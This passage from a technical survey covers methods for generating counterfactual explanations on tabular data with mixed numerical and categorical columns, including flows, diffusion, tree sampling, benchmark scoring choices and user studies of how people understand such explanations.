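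During training, the flow encodes a row, adds random noise to its latent point and decodes the result. The training objective is

λ × negative log-likelihood + decision loss + squared distance from the original row

Once trained, the flow can generate any number of counterfactuals for a new person by adding different noise, with no further search.

Sumiya and Shouno tested what each loss term contributes and found that modeling the population wasn't enough to produce useful explanations for individuals. On the Adult dataset, a flow trained on likelihood alone raised the predicted probability for 42% of its counterfactuals. Adding the decision loss increased this success rate to 98%, but also increased the average distance from the original row from 2.7 to 18. Adding the distance term reduced the distance to 2.4, with a success rate of 99%.

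On all three datasets, three generators based on variational autoencoders produced nearly the same average counterfactual for every person, while FastDCFlow's varied from person to person. GeCo, an evolutionary search, found closer rows than FastDCFlow on the Adult dataset, at a distance of 1.6, but it took 25 seconds per explanation, while FastDCFlow took less than a hundredth of a second.

The five measures in this test cover distance, success, time and two kinds of diversity, but not plausibility. The likelihood also had a weight λ of only 0.01 in the training objective, so the results don't show whether the flow made the counterfactuals more realistic.

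### Steering a diffusion model

A diffusion model learns to generate data by learning to remove noise. In *Diffusion-Guided Counterfactual Generation for Model Explainability*, Madaan and Bedathur (2023) presented their method as the first to use a diffusion model for counterfactuals in structured data. *Tabular Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations*, by Zhang, Barr and Paisley (preprint 2025, journal version February 2026), introduced TDCE, which works directly on the columns instead of in a latent space.

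Quantities and categories get different noise. For a standardised quantity x₀, the noisy value is

xₜ = √ᾱₜ × x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) × ε

where ε is a random draw from a normal distribution and ᾱₜ falls from about 1 to about 0 as the noise increases. For a column with K categories, the probabilities after t steps are

ᾱₜ × (one-hot code) + (1 − ᾱₜ)/K

When ᾱₜ is 0.7, the applicant's housing category is "renting" with probability 0.8 and each of the other two with probability 0.1. When ᾱₜ reaches 0, all three are equally likely. A network learns to predict the original row from the noisy one, and the program uses the network's prediction to remove the noise in small steps.

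TDCE generates a counterfactual by adding noise to the query row, then removing it step by step, using the classifier to guide each step. In theory, each step should multiply the probability of every possible row by the classifier's probability of approval. For categorical columns, this would require scoring every combination of categories at every step, and eight columns with ten categories each have 100 million combinations.

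TDCE avoids this with the soft category values of Gumbel-softmax and two approximations. The first replaces the Gumbel-softmax density with a simpler one, and the second treats the classifier's log-probability as a straight line near the current values. The guided step then becomes

log p(x̃ₜ | x̃ₜ₊₁, approval) ≈ x̃ₜ · (log π̄ + λg) + constant

Here x̃ₜ is the soft list, π̄ contains the diffusion model's category probabilities, g is the classifier's gradient, and λ sets the steering strength. The program adds λg to the log-probabilities and rescales.

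Suppose the diffusion model gives the applicant's housing probabilities of 0.6 for renting, 0.1 for living with family and 0.3 for owning, and λg equals the bank's own points for these categories, 0, 0.4 and 1.0. The weights become 0.6, 0.1 × e^0.4 = 0.149 and 0.3 × e^1.0 = 0.815. Rescaling them to sum to 1 gives probabilities of 0.38, 0.10 and 0.52. The classifier has made owning the most likely category, but the new probabilities still depend on the diffusion model's original ones.

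For numerical columns, TDCE shifts each step towards approval and back towards the query row. The formula for categorical columns doesn't pull towards the query row, so only the trace of the original category left in the noisy starting row makes keeping it more likely. When a column must stay fixed, TDCE inserts a noisy copy of its original value at every step and the exact value at the end. This lets the other columns adapt to the fixed value, because inserting it only at the end could produce an unlikely combination.

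Choosing the temperature of the soft values involves a trade-off. In a simulation, the first approximation became less accurate as the temperature rose. The paper also gives bounds on the error, but the formulas in the main text don't match those in the preprint's appendix, so the simulation is better evidence. At low temperatures, the classifier's gradient becomes erratic or vanishes, and most of the change in the decision then comes from the numerical variables. TDCE therefore starts at a high temperature and gradually lowers it. On the Lending Club data, a temperature of 0.3 best reproduced the categories of the desired class.

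### What the diffusion experiments measured

Zhang and colleagues used 1,000 test rows from each of four datasets. The table gives the journal version's results on Adult. Distance covers only the numerical columns. Category mismatch is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the counterfactuals have the same mix of categories as the desired class. The resemblance ratio compares how well two autoencoders reconstruct the counterfactual, one trained on the desired class and the other on the original class. A value below 1 means the counterfactual looks more like the desired class than the original class.

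| Method | Validity | Numerical distance | Category mismatch | Resemblance ratio | Seconds per 100 rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 search | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 1.31 | 1.1 |
| C-CHVAE | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.11 | 1.89 | 1.3 |
| REVISE | 0.58 | 0.99 | 0.11 | 1.11 | 1.2 |
| CounterNet | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.09 | 0.96 | 0.2 |
| FastDCFlow | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.98 | 0.1 |
| TDCE | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.03 | 0.90 | 0.5 |

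CounterNet trains its counterfactual generator together with the classifier, so it can't explain a model that already exists. TDCE doesn't have that restriction, and it matched CounterNet's validity while producing rows that looked more like the desired class. It had the highest validity on all four datasets, tying with at least one other method on three. When one column was held fixed, TDCE's validity on the Adult dataset fell to 0.86.

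The journal version adds FastDCFlow and a variant of the 2017 search that looks for more realistic rows. On Adult, the variant raised validity from 0.57 to 0.87 and improved the resemblance ratio from 1.31 to 1.01, but it also increased the numerical distance from 0.27 to 0.97. Much of the 2017 search's advantage in distance therefore came from stopping at rows that didn't resemble the desired class, and many of those rows weren't valid.

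The figures for the older methods vary between studies. REVISE and C-CHVAE found valid rows for about 60% of people here, but Redelmeier and colleagues reported 100% for both, using a different classifier and their own version of the Adult dataset.

These experiments are a weak test of TDCE's main innovation, because the four datasets together have 31 numerical columns and only seven categorical ones. Two of the datasets have one categorical column each. The version of Adult used here has two, compared with eight in the version that Panagiotou and Ntoutsi used.

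A method can also score well on the category measure without producing good explanations. On the Lending Club data, the classifier's decision depended mainly on the credit score and less on the one categorical column, a loan term of 36 or 60 months. The other methods mostly left the term unchanged. TDCE's counterfactuals matched the mix of terms in the desired class almost exactly, which Zhang and colleagues treat as a strength. But a generator could get a perfect score by drawing each person's term at random from the desired class, regardless of their current term. For an applicant whose credit score is the main obstacle, an unnecessary change of loan term makes the explanation less sparse.

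*Tabular Diffusion based Actionable Counterfactual Explanations for Network Intrusion Detection*, another 2025 method, also uses separate noise for numerical and categorical variables. It trains its guiding classifier on the diffusion model's outputs, whereas TDCE can use any existing classifier that provides gradients. The intrusion-detection method also compresses its trained model so that generating an explanation takes fewer steps.

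### One column at a time with decision trees

Redelmeier and colleagues avoid neural networks altogether. Their method, MCCE, uses the chain rule of probability, which splits the likelihood of a row into one factor per column. If the applicant's age is fixed, the rule gives

P(housing | age) × P(education | age, housing) × p(income | age, housing, education)

MCCE fits one decision tree for each factor. To draw a value, it follows the tree to a leaf and copies the value from a random training row there. For a 30-year-old applicant, the first tree might lead to a leaf of people aged 25 to 34, from which the program draws "lives with family". The second tree uses the age and this housing status, and the program draws a master's degree. It then draws an income of 47 from the third tree. The bank's formula gives 2.35 + 0.4 + 1.0 − 3.2 = 0.55, so the application is approved.

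The program repeats this 50,000 times for each person and then filters the results:

1. Discard every row that doesn't get the desired decision.
2. Keep the rows that change the fewest columns.
3. Among those, return the row with the smallest Gower distance.

Trees avoid the encoding problem because they don't place categories on a scale. A tree can split on whether someone rents, and a leaf can hold any mixture of housing categories. Each sampled value is a real category, so there are no blends of categories to round. MCCE also doesn't compute densities, so it doesn't have to weigh them against probabilities. Instead, likely rows appear more often among the samples.

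Copying is less suited to numerical columns. MCCE can suggest buying a home on an unchanged income of 40 only if someone in the leaf has an income of exactly 40 and MCCE happens to draw that value. In this version of Give Me Some Credit, all ten columns are numerical, and MCCE changed four of them on average, compared with 1.6 for DiCE.

The next table gives averages for 1,000 people from the Adult dataset, each described by 13 columns. Age and sex were supposed to stay fixed. "Real rows" applies MCCE's filter to the dataset itself instead of to new samples. The table's last column is the distance to the five nearest rows in the data, so a lower number means a more typical row. All five methods found a valid row for every person.

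| Method | Columns changed | Fixed columns changed | Total scaled change | Distance from the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-CHVAE | 8.74 | 1.33 | 3.21 | 0.05 |
| REVISE | 8.15 | 1.33 | 2.97 | 0.12 |
| DiCE | 1.56 | 0.12 | 0.95 | 0.47 |
| Real rows | 3.42 | 0 | 1.05 | 0.13 |
| MCCE | 2.34 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.18 |

C-CHVAE's rows were the most typical, but they changed two thirds of the columns, often including age or sex. DiCE's rows changed little but were far from the data. MCCE did reasonably well on both typicality and the amount of change, and it left the fixed columns unchanged, which makes it the most useful of the five for someone who wants advice.

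Two features of the test helped the method. Redelmeier and colleagues reduced every categorical column to two values, so the test doesn't show how the trees handle a column with many values, such as occupation. They also fitted the trees to the whole dataset, including the people whose decisions they were explaining. The method could therefore copy a person's own values, which made leaving a column unchanged easier than it would be for a new applicant.

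### When the real route is a rare one

All these methods can leave out a real route to approval because few people in the data have taken it. Suppose only 20 of the bank's 10,000 past applicants live with family and have a master's degree. The loan applicant is about to finish a master's and could move in with their parents. If they did both, the bank would approve them with a score of 0.2, and that route is much easier for them than buying a home or earning 54 thousand.

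A program that rejects any combination held by fewer than 1% of applicants will never suggest this one, which about 0.2% hold. A penalty can instead discourage the combination without ruling it out. If the penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, this combination adds 6.2. Owning a home and having a bachelor's degree adds only 1.9 if 15% of applicants fit that description.

Steering a diffusion model towards approval doesn't necessarily help either. Suppose the model gives someone with a master's degree probabilities of 0.49 for renting, 0.01 for living with family and 0.5 for owning. If λg again equals the bank's points, the probability of living with family falls to 0.008, because owning gains more from the steering.

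MCCE has no likelihood threshold, so it is more likely to find the route. If the trees reproduce the data accurately, about 100 of the 50,000 samples will have this combination. But the filter ranks rows with fewer changes higher, so it would still select a sample in which the applicant only buys a home. The applicant would have to rule out home ownership before the final selection.

Average scores can't reveal such omissions, because never suggesting a combination held by 0.2% of people barely lowers a method's average. Redelmeier and colleagues report that MCCE performs almost as well with a small subset of the training data. Using a subset reduces computation, but a random 1% of the bank's records would have an 82% chance of containing none of the 20 people. A better test would use an exact solver to list the small changes that lead to approval, pick out those that produce combinations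 rare in the data, and count how many each generator finds.

The classifier's approval of a rare row may be less reliable because it has learned from only 20 such people, and the bank might decide differently after retraining the model. This justifies warning the applicant, but not withholding the option. The program could show the option along with the number of past applicants who fit it.

A language model could in principle supply information that the table lacks. It can write a record as text, one column at a time, using the same chain rule as MCCE but with words instead of codes. It might give graduates living with their parents a more realistic probability than the bank's 20 records do, because it has learned from other text that many graduates do so. A tabular foundation model, which learns from many tables before it receives the bank's, could also predict a record column by column.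 Either model's predictions could reflect patterns that don't hold for this bank's applicants, and a language model can write a category that doesn't exist in the table. The program would still have to check that each row is legal and submit it to the bank's classifier.

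## What benchmarks measure and what people learn

Researchers compare counterfactual methods by running them on the same tables and averaging a few scores, such as the share of valid rows and the number of changed columns. They can calculate each score in more than one way, and on tables with categorical columns the choice can determine which method ranks first.

Suppose a bank records income, savings, housing and education, and two programs each try to explain ten of its refusals. For eight of the ten people, the first program finds an altered row that the bank's classifier approves. It raises income for all eight and savings for four of them, and these changes total 0.2 on average when each is measured as a fraction of its column's range. The second program returns a row for all ten people and changes only their housing. The classifier approves all ten rows as lists of numbers, but four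 contain blends of housing categories, such as (0.6, 0, 0.4), and it refuses those four when each blend is replaced with a single category.

| Score | Income program | Housing program | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid before decoding | 80% | 100% | housing |
| Valid after decoding | 80% | 60% | income |
| Columns changed | 1.5 | 1 | housing |
| Encoded entries changed | 1.5 | 2 | income |
| Columns changed, counting each failure as all four | 2.0 | 2.2 | income |
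| Distance, quantities only | 0.2 | 0 | housing |
| Distance, adding 1 per changed category | 0.2 | 1 | income |

The scores cover only rows that are valid after decoding, except for the two validity scores and the one that counts failures. Either program can do better on validity, sparsity or proximity.

Validity should be checked on the decoded row, and sparsity should count how many of the table's original columns changed. Proximity is harder to settle, because any measure that covers both types of column must weigh a change of category against a numerical change. Leaving out the categorical columns avoids this problem, but then a change of category adds nothing to the distance. The published comparisons of TABCF and TDCE both measured distance on the numerical columns alone.

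Leaving out the cases where a program fails favours a program that answers only the easy ones, while counting failures as the worst possible result mixes validity into every other score. It is more informative to report validity separately, then compare the two programs on the people for whom both succeeded.

Benchmarks can even differ on whether a higher score is better for the same metric. In the CEL benchmark, sparsity is the share of columns that change, so 0.9 is poor. In an older benchmark from the University of Antwerp, it is the share that stay the same, so 0.9 is good.

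### The CEL benchmark

Furman and colleagues released CEL in July 2026 to make comparisons more consistent. They ran 14 methods on 18 datasets with the same data splits, classifiers and scores. Ten explain individual decisions, and the other four look for changes that would work for a whole population or groups within it.

The benchmark is large, but much of it has no categorical variables. Its five regression datasets, where the model predicts a number, have only numerical columns. The main results for individual explanations come from seven other datasets, only three of which are mixed: Adult, the credit default table and Give Me Some Credit. The scores are averages over two classifiers, logistic regression and a neural network.

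Furman and colleagues combine Euclidean distance on the numerical columns with Hamming distance on the categorical ones, and weight each part by its share of the columns. The credit default table has 14 numerical and 9 categorical columns, so the weights are 14/23 and 9/23. Hamming distance can mean either the share or the number of categorical columns that differ, and the main text describes the formula only in words that fit both meanings. If it is the share, changing one category adds 1/23 to the distance, as much as moving one numerical value by 7% of its range. If it is the number, the same change adds 9/23, as much as moving one numerical value by 64% of its range.

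Most methods for individual explanations produced valid rows for everyone. CADEX, a gradient method, found the closest rows, and DiCE changed the fewest columns. C-CHVAE and PPCEF, which uses a normalizing flow, produced rows that were almost all valid and had high likelihood. C-CHVAE was also the fastest, at 11.7 seconds on average, compared with 474 seconds for the prototype method by Van Looveren and Klaise.

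These rankings pool mixed and numerical datasets, so it is hard to tell from them how well each method handles categories. On the mixed tables, CADEX had only moderate validity. AReS, which looks for one fixed change that would suit everybody, reached 17% validity on Adult. A single change works poorly for categories, since advice to buy a home can't help anyone who already owns one. GLANCE, which can give different groups different changes, had much higher validity.

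DiCE's result is hard to reconcile with the TABCF comparison, in which DiCE changed 85% of the numerical columns. However, the two studies prepared their data differently and may have used different versions of DiCE.

CEL's software can convert rows back to the original columns before scoring them, but its four main properties are validity, proximity, sparsity and plausibility, not coherence. The main results don't show how often a method produced a blend of categories, or how often converting the blend to a real category reversed the decision.

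### How legality changed the Antwerp rankings

Mazzine and Martens (2021) counted illegal rows in their Antwerp benchmark, *A Framework and Benchmarking Study for Counterfactual Generating Methods on Tabular Data*. They tested ten algorithms on 22 datasets, of which eight were categorical, nine numerical and five mixed. The models were neural networks with one hidden layer, and the algorithms had 3,925 rows to explain.

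The algorithms were ranked twice. The first ranking accepted any row that changed the decision. The second also required each one-hot list to contain a single 1 and each quantity to stay within the range of the data. In three datasets, it also required certain columns to agree, such as an image's width, height and ratio. The next table gives average ranks for closeness (Euclidean distance) on the mixed datasets, where 1 is best.

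| Algorithm | Any valid row | Valid and legal rows only |
|---|---|---|
| Growing Spheres | 2.2 | 6.0 |
| SEDC | 3.5 | 5.4 |
| DiCE | 4.6 | 5.6 |
| CADEX | 6.1 | 3.2 |

Growing Spheres went from first place to joint last among all ten algorithms because it treats every one-hot entry as an ordinary number. On the purely categorical datasets, its rows were 0.48 away from the originals on average. Any real change of category moves at least one entry from 0 to 1, a distance of at least 1, so many of its "closest" rows can't have been real changes of category.

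On the mixed datasets, DiCE found a valid row for 896 of 1,000 people, and SEDC, which replaces values with column averages, found one for 863. When the rows also had to be legal, CADEX came first, succeeding for 597 people, and SEDC was second with 114.

CADEX's first place for closeness in the second ranking is misleading, because Mazzine and Martens gave every failure the worst rank and the other algorithms failed far more often. CADEX's legal rows were 11.25 away on average, about five times as far as SEDC's at 2.19. But these averages leave out failures, which favors SEDC because it succeeded for only 11% of people.

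The distance formula also affected the result. Before the legality rules were applied, Growing Spheres produced the closest rows on mixed data by Euclidean distance, but SEDC produced the closest by a measure that divides changes in quantities by the MAD. By that measure, SEDC beat Growing Spheres on 44.5% of rows and lost on 26.8%. Some average distances ran into the millions, probably because a few columns had a MAD close to zero and dominated the distance.

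Mazzine and Martens also ran each algorithm twice on the same rows. ALIBIC, a gradient method, returned the same explanation both times for 92% of rows in numerical datasets but only 24% in mixed ones, so an applicant who asked twice could easily have received different advice.

These results are for 2021 software with default settings, so they don't rank today's versions. They may also be somewhat unfair to the 2021 versions. DiCE normally converts its result to whole categories, yet it produced legal rows for at most about 11% of people on the mixed datasets. The limits on quantities, or the way the benchmark passed encoded columns to DiCE, probably explain part of this low rate.

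### What people learned from a drink-driving app

All these scores stand in for testing whether an explanation helps anyone, which few researchers have done. *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) cites a review of 117 papers on counterfactual explanation, of which only 21% included any test with users and about 7% tested a specific property of the method.

Their own experiment compared numerical and categorical columns directly. The 127 participants used a simulated app called SafeLimit, which predicts whether someone is over the legal alcohol limit for driving. It uses three quantities (units drunk, body weight and length of the drinking period) and two binary categories (gender, and whether the stomach is full or empty). The predictions came from the Widmark equation, a standard way to estimate blood alcohol.

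In the training phase, participants saw 40 people's details one at a time and guessed whether each person was over the limit. They then saw the correct answer along with a sentence that depended on their group:

- The counterfactual group read, for example, that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk 3 units instead of 4.
- The causal group read that John was over the limit because he drank 4 units.
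- The control group read only that John was over the limit.

The test phase had 40 new cases with no answers or explanations. Each question specified which column to consider, such as the person's weight, with eight questions per column.

Across both phases, the counterfactual group answered 63.6% of questions correctly, the causal group 61.4% and the control group 59.0%. Only the 4.6-percentage-point difference between the counterfactual and control groups was statistically significant. Half of the cases were over the limit, so guessing would have scored about 50%.

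The type of column mattered more. Accuracy rose from training to test for gender and stomach fullness but stayed about the same for units, weight and duration. In the test phase, participants were more accurate on both categorical columns than on weight or duration. During training, they were more accurate on gender than on any other column, but no more accurate on stomach fullness than on the numerical columns.

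The improvement was similar in all three groups, including the one that received no explanations, although it is often read as evidence that people learn more from explanations about categories. Warren and colleagues attribute the improvement to practice with the cases. They also suspect that accuracy depends on how many values a column can take, not on whether it is categorical. Participants in the study were more accurate on units, which had four different values, than on weight, which had 36, or duration, which had 60.

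The choice of cases may also partly explain why the categories were easier. For each gender question, the researchers chose a person whose result would change if their gender changed. The equation gives a woman a higher blood alcohol level than a man with the same details, so every woman in these questions was over the limit and every man was under it. Anyone who noticed this could answer all eight gender questions without looking at the other columns. The same shortcut works for stomach fullness but not for weight, because a 90 kg person can be on either side of the limit depending on how much they drank.

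The counterfactual group rated its explanations clearly higher than the causal group did, even though the two groups' accuracy did not differ significantly. On a satisfaction scale from 8 to 40, the counterfactual group averaged 27.8, the control group 25.9 and the causal group 22.8. Trust scores came in the same order. A study that collected only ratings would therefore have found a large advantage for counterfactual explanations, although the accuracy test found little or none.

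Warren's doctoral thesis, *User-centred Counterfactual Explanations for Explainable AI* (2024), describes two further experiments, with 136 and 211 participants. Across all three experiments, counterfactual explanations improved understanding and did slightly better than causal ones, and people understood explanations about categories more readily than those about quantities. This repetition makes it less likely that the first result was due to chance.

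### Turning quantities into categories

If categories are easier to understand, a program could favour explanations that change them. Warren, Smyth and Keane (2022), in *"Better" Counterfactuals, Ones People Can Understand*, checked how often such explanations occur naturally. In seven datasets, they looked for pairs of similar rows with different outcomes and counted those that differed in at least one categorical variable. They treated numerical values as equal if they were within a fifth of a standard deviation of each other.

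The next table gives the number of rows for which they found such a pair, depending on how many columns differed.

| Dataset | Rows | One difference | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood alcohol | 4,748 | 19 | 1,302 | 4,574 |
| Contraceptive choice | 1,425 | 236 | 1,050 | 1,345 |
| Cleveland heart disease | 303 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Horse colic | 300 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Credit | 690 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| German Credit | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
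| Thyroid | 2,753 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

According to the paper's text, five of the datasets had no such pairs with up to three differences, but its table shows one pair in the horse colic data and three in German Credit. The conclusion that such pairs are rare still holds.

It is less clear that categories are the reason. The horse colic data have 26 columns and only 300 rows, so few pairs of any kind will agree on 23 columns. The paper's percentages are shares of all rows, not of close pairs, so they can't separate a shortage of categorical differences from a shortage of similar rows. The count also covers only pairs already in the data, but a solver can suggest that the loan applicant buy a home even if no past applicant matches the resulting row.

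Warren, Smyth and Keane propose presenting quantities as categories. Their program finds 20 candidate counterfactuals based on pairs of real rows, then relabels the quantities that changed. They tried two ways of relabelling them.

The global version splits each column at its median. In the blood alcohol data the median weight is 94 kg, so a change from 90 to 100 kg becomes a change from low to high, but a change from 100 to 115 kg disappears because both weights are high. The program could explain only about 39% of cases when it rejected every candidate in which any change disappeared. It could explain about 80% when it required just one change to remain, but some of those explanations still contained ordinary numbers.

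The local version labels each new value "higher" or "lower" than the old one, so no change is lost. It gives priority to candidates with few changes and, among those, to the ones whose changes go in the directions that most of the 20 candidates share. If 15 of the 20 have a higher weight, a higher weight scores 0.75 and a lower one scores 0.25.

The tests measured how many cases each version could explain and how far its counterfactuals were from the original rows, relative to the distance between existing pairs. The average relative distance was 0.99 for the local version and 1.05 for the global one, compared with 0.93 for a baseline that picks the closest candidate. Choosing explanations for their direction therefore increased the distance only slightly. But the program calculated these distances from the original numbers, before relabelling them, so they don't measure how much information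 the labels lose.

The loss would be serious for the loan applicant. The median income in the bank's five example records is 40, so the applicant's income counts as low and the required 54 counts as high. But 41 also counts as high, and the bank would refuse the applicant at that income, with a score of −0.65. "Your income would have had to be higher" also covers incomes that the bank would refuse, even though the number behind each label belongs to a valid row. A renter with a bachelor's degree who earns 45 already has a high income, so the global version can't describe the raise they need.

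The labels are more useful for someone, such as an auditor, who wants a general idea of how a model behaves. Warren, Smyth and Keane recommend them for that purpose and for cases where exact records would reveal private information. They add that a program can supply the original figures to anyone who needs them.

Warren, Byrne and Keane later tested the idea on 211 people in *Categorical and continuous features in counterfactual explanations of AI systems* (2023; extended version 2024). Participants predicted the app's decisions more accurately from quantities that had been converted to categories than from ordinary quantities. This supports the claim that the labels are easier to learn. The applicant's problem remains, though, because a person can learn that high earners tend to be approved without learning that the threshold is 54.

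### Ranges instead of labels

Giving ranges makes quantities easier to use without discarding the threshold. VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions*, compared single values with ranges in a loan task with 252 participants. Some participants were told, for instance, that the application would succeed with an income of $854, and others with an income from $412 to $1,013. The program that produced the ranges guaranteed approval for any application within all of them.

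Participants then answered twelve questions about which changes would lead to approval, whether new applications would succeed and which column was closest to reversing the decision. Those who saw ranges were more confident and got 9.24 right on average, compared with 5.46 for those who saw single values. There was no clear difference in understanding between tables, sentences and charts, although people answered about two minutes faster with charts than with sentences.

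Part of this large effect comes from the questions, since a range contains information that a single value lacks. Someone who knows only that $854 is enough can't be sure about $800. Many participants given single values assumed that an application close to the suggested one would probably succeed, which isn't guaranteed. But applicants lack the same information, and a range would give it to them too.

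All four columns in this experiment were numerical, so the results don't show whether a similar explanation would work for categories. The equivalent would list every category that would produce the desired outcome. For example, with an income of 46 and a bachelor's degree, the loan applicant could either live with family or own a home.

### Do people want the fewest changes?

A study of house prices casts doubt on sparsity as a measure of what people find useful. In *Capturing Users' Reality*, Förster, Hühn and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to sort German houses into eight price ranges, using numerical and categorical features such as floor area, heating and condition. Their search favours counterfactual houses that resemble many real ones. They compared it with a version of Wachter and colleagues' objective that favours only small changes and measures changes in categories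 by counting mismatches.

The realistic search changed more columns, a median of six rather than three. In one example, it explained a higher price by changing a house's condition from in need of renovation to well-kept and adding floor heating, two parking spaces and seven square metres.

The researchers had 46 students rate houses from 0 to 3 without knowing where the houses came from. The last row of the table is for houses whose values the researchers drew at random, one column at a time.

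| Houses | How real | How typical |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic search | 1.78 | 1.32 |
| Small-change search | 1.50 | 1.12 |
| Real houses | 1.70 | 1.44 |
| Random combinations | 1.06 | 0.82 |

Students also judged how well each counterfactual explained the difference in price. They rated the one from the realistic search higher in 63% of pairs, even though they noticed that it changed more. The evidence for this preference is weak, because the p-value was reported as below 0.1 but not as below 0.05. The evidence from the realism ratings is stronger. Förster and colleagues call the combination of realism and suitability "coherence", but the students' ratings of how real and typical the counterfactuals were are closer to a measure of plausibility, because both searches returned only whole categories.

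A benchmark that rewards few changes would rank the small-change search first, but the students tended to prefer explanations with more changes. However, they were judging explanations of a price and weren't selling a house themselves. An owner deciding what to renovate might well prefer three changes to six.

The drink-driving study has a similar limitation. Participants already knew that drinking more makes people more likely to exceed the legal limit, so they had less to learn about units of alcohol than they would in an unfamiliar field. Its categorical variables also had only two values each, whereas a column for occupation can have dozens. The study tested how well participants could predict the app's decisions, not whether they could act on them. They did best on gender, which would be the least useful column to someone deciding whether to have another drink.

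## Whether tables are harder than images and text

A program that turns a frown into a smile can lighten a few pixels by one shade, check whether the classifier's score improved, and continue in the same direction. A program that changes someone's record cannot adjust marital status this way, because the person is either married or not, and a score for any value in between would not correspond to a real person.

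This difference is one part of a wider argument that counterfactual explanations are harder to make for tables than for images or text. The full argument has five premises:

1. Pixels are continuous and all of one kind, while a table's columns differ in type and unit.
2. Images and text have strong general generative models, while each table has its own columns and often few rows.
3. A viewer sees at once that an image or a sentence is wrong, while a bad row looks like any other.
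4. Cells state facts about a person, so a change has to be possible and not merely look right.
5. Pixels and word edits have a usable default distance, while mixed columns have none.

All five are at least partly true, but some of them separate tables only from images, because text shares the same difficulty.

### How programs change images and text

Most recent methods for images use diffusion models. Guo, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *MaskDiME*, add a smile to a photograph as follows.

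1. The program adds noise to the photograph but stops 60 steps into a 200-step process, so the overall layout of the face survives.
2. A network trained on faces removes a little of the noise and estimates what the finished picture will look like.
3. The classifier scores this estimate, and its gradient steers the next step towards "smiling". Two other terms in the loss keep the estimate similar to the original photograph.
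4. The program applies the change only where the gradient is largest, in about 5% of the pixels. Everywhere else, it puts back the original photograph with the matching amount of noise.
5. The program repeats steps 2 to 4 until no noise is left, choosing the pixels afresh each time.

A newer method replaces diffusion with flow matching, in which a network directly predicts the direction a noisy image should move in. *CLEAR* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used this technique to change a classifier's decision about smiling for 99.6% of faces and about age for 100%. A face recognition network still matched every altered face to the original person.

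For text, a language model can do the rewriting. In *iFlip* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026), the model receives a text, the classifier's label and the desired label, and writes an edited version. If the classifier doesn't give the new version the desired label, the language model gets feedback and tries again, up to a fixed number of attempts. The feedback can be the classifier's confidence, a list of the words that most influenced the classifier, or the language model's own critique.

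This changed the label of 96% to 100% of film reviews, depending on the language model and the feedback. It worked for only 44% to 83% of examples in SNLI, where the classifier predicts whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. This is possibly because an SNLI edit has to change how the classifier relates two sentences, while a film review only needs a different tone. In an example from *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), a language model answers that "An animal is running outside" entails a statement about a dog chasing a ball across a field. It then has to edit the first sentence to get the opposite answer. The original answer is wrong, since the animal could be a cat, so the edit has to change the model's answer and not the actual relation between the sentences.

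### Small steps and whole words

The gradient in the third step of the image method depends on pixels being continuous. *Tabular Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* makes the same point about guided diffusion in general, and its own method needs soft category values to get a gradient. Van Looveren and Klaise also needed an extra step for categorical variables but not for handwritten digits.

Recent methods can still produce invalid categories, a problem images don't have because a slightly wrong pixel value is still a valid one. *Synthesising Counterfactual Explanations via Label-Conditional Gaussian Mixture Variational Autoencoders* (Jiang, Leofante and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that searches the latent space of an autoencoder and then rounds each one-hot entry separately to 0 or 1. Housing at (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) becomes (0, 0, 0), which is no housing status, and (0.6, 0, 0.6)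 becomes (1, 0, 1), which is renting and owning at once.

Discrete variables don't clearly make tables harder to explain than text, because text is discrete too. No word lies halfway between "good" and "bad", yet one of the earliest counterfactual methods was for documents. In 2013, Martens and Provost explained why a classifier had labelled a web page as adult content by finding words whose removal would change the label. Wachter and colleagues considered this the closest earlier work to their own in machine learning, but noted that the method, which handled discrete words, would not extend easily to continuous variables.

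Tables have no change as simple as removing a word from a text. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) measured how much each part of an input mattered to a classifier. For text, they blanked out one word at a time. A table cell must hold a meaningful value, so for tables they averaged the classifier's output over the values the column might take, given the rest of the row.

On the other hand, text has far more possible changes than a table like the loan applicant's, which has nine combinations of housing and education. A 50-word review and a vocabulary of 30,000 words allow about 1.5 million ways to replace one word and over a trillion ways to replace two. A colour image 256 pixels wide and high is larger still, with 196,608 numbers. A gradient gives a direction for changing all of them at once, but following it doesn't prove that no closer counterfactual exists.

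Exact solvers can prove that a counterfactual is the smallest possible change for many tables, and for small ones a program can try every row. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can find the smallest change that would alter their own predictions. It uses tables because checking a model's answer requires knowing the right one, and trying every possible input would be impossible with free text. The researchers built three tables with two to four columns and between 1,600 and 1,936 possible rows, turned each row into sentences, and collected the model's prediction for every one.

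### General models and particular tables

Image and text methods can start from pretrained models. *FiRe* (2026), another image method, attributes the success of diffusion models in this field to how much they have learned about what images look like. Guo and colleagues reused existing networks without further training. Zeng and colleagues used one pretrained autoencoder, unchanged, for both human faces and animals. Wang and colleagues used the same three language models for film reviews, news articles and SNLI.

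Generative models are harder to reuse for tables than for images and text. Panagiotou and colleagues observe that most were designed for vision and are hard to adapt to mixed columns. They trained a new autoencoder for every table, with 4,000 passes through the data. Jiang and colleagues train their autoencoder on the classifier's predictions, so a bank that replaces its classifier also needs a new autoencoder. A model that has learned how housing relates to income in one bank's records has no obvious use in a hospital whose table has neither column.

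The lack of rows is a weaker reason to think tables are harder than images. CelebA-HQ, the collection of celebrity photographs used in these face experiments, has 30,000 images, about as many as the 32,000 rows of the Adult data on which Panagiotou and colleagues trained. Rows are scarce in some tables, such as German Credit, which has 1,000. Image generators are also less general than they seem, since Zeng and colleagues had to use one flow model for faces and another for animals.

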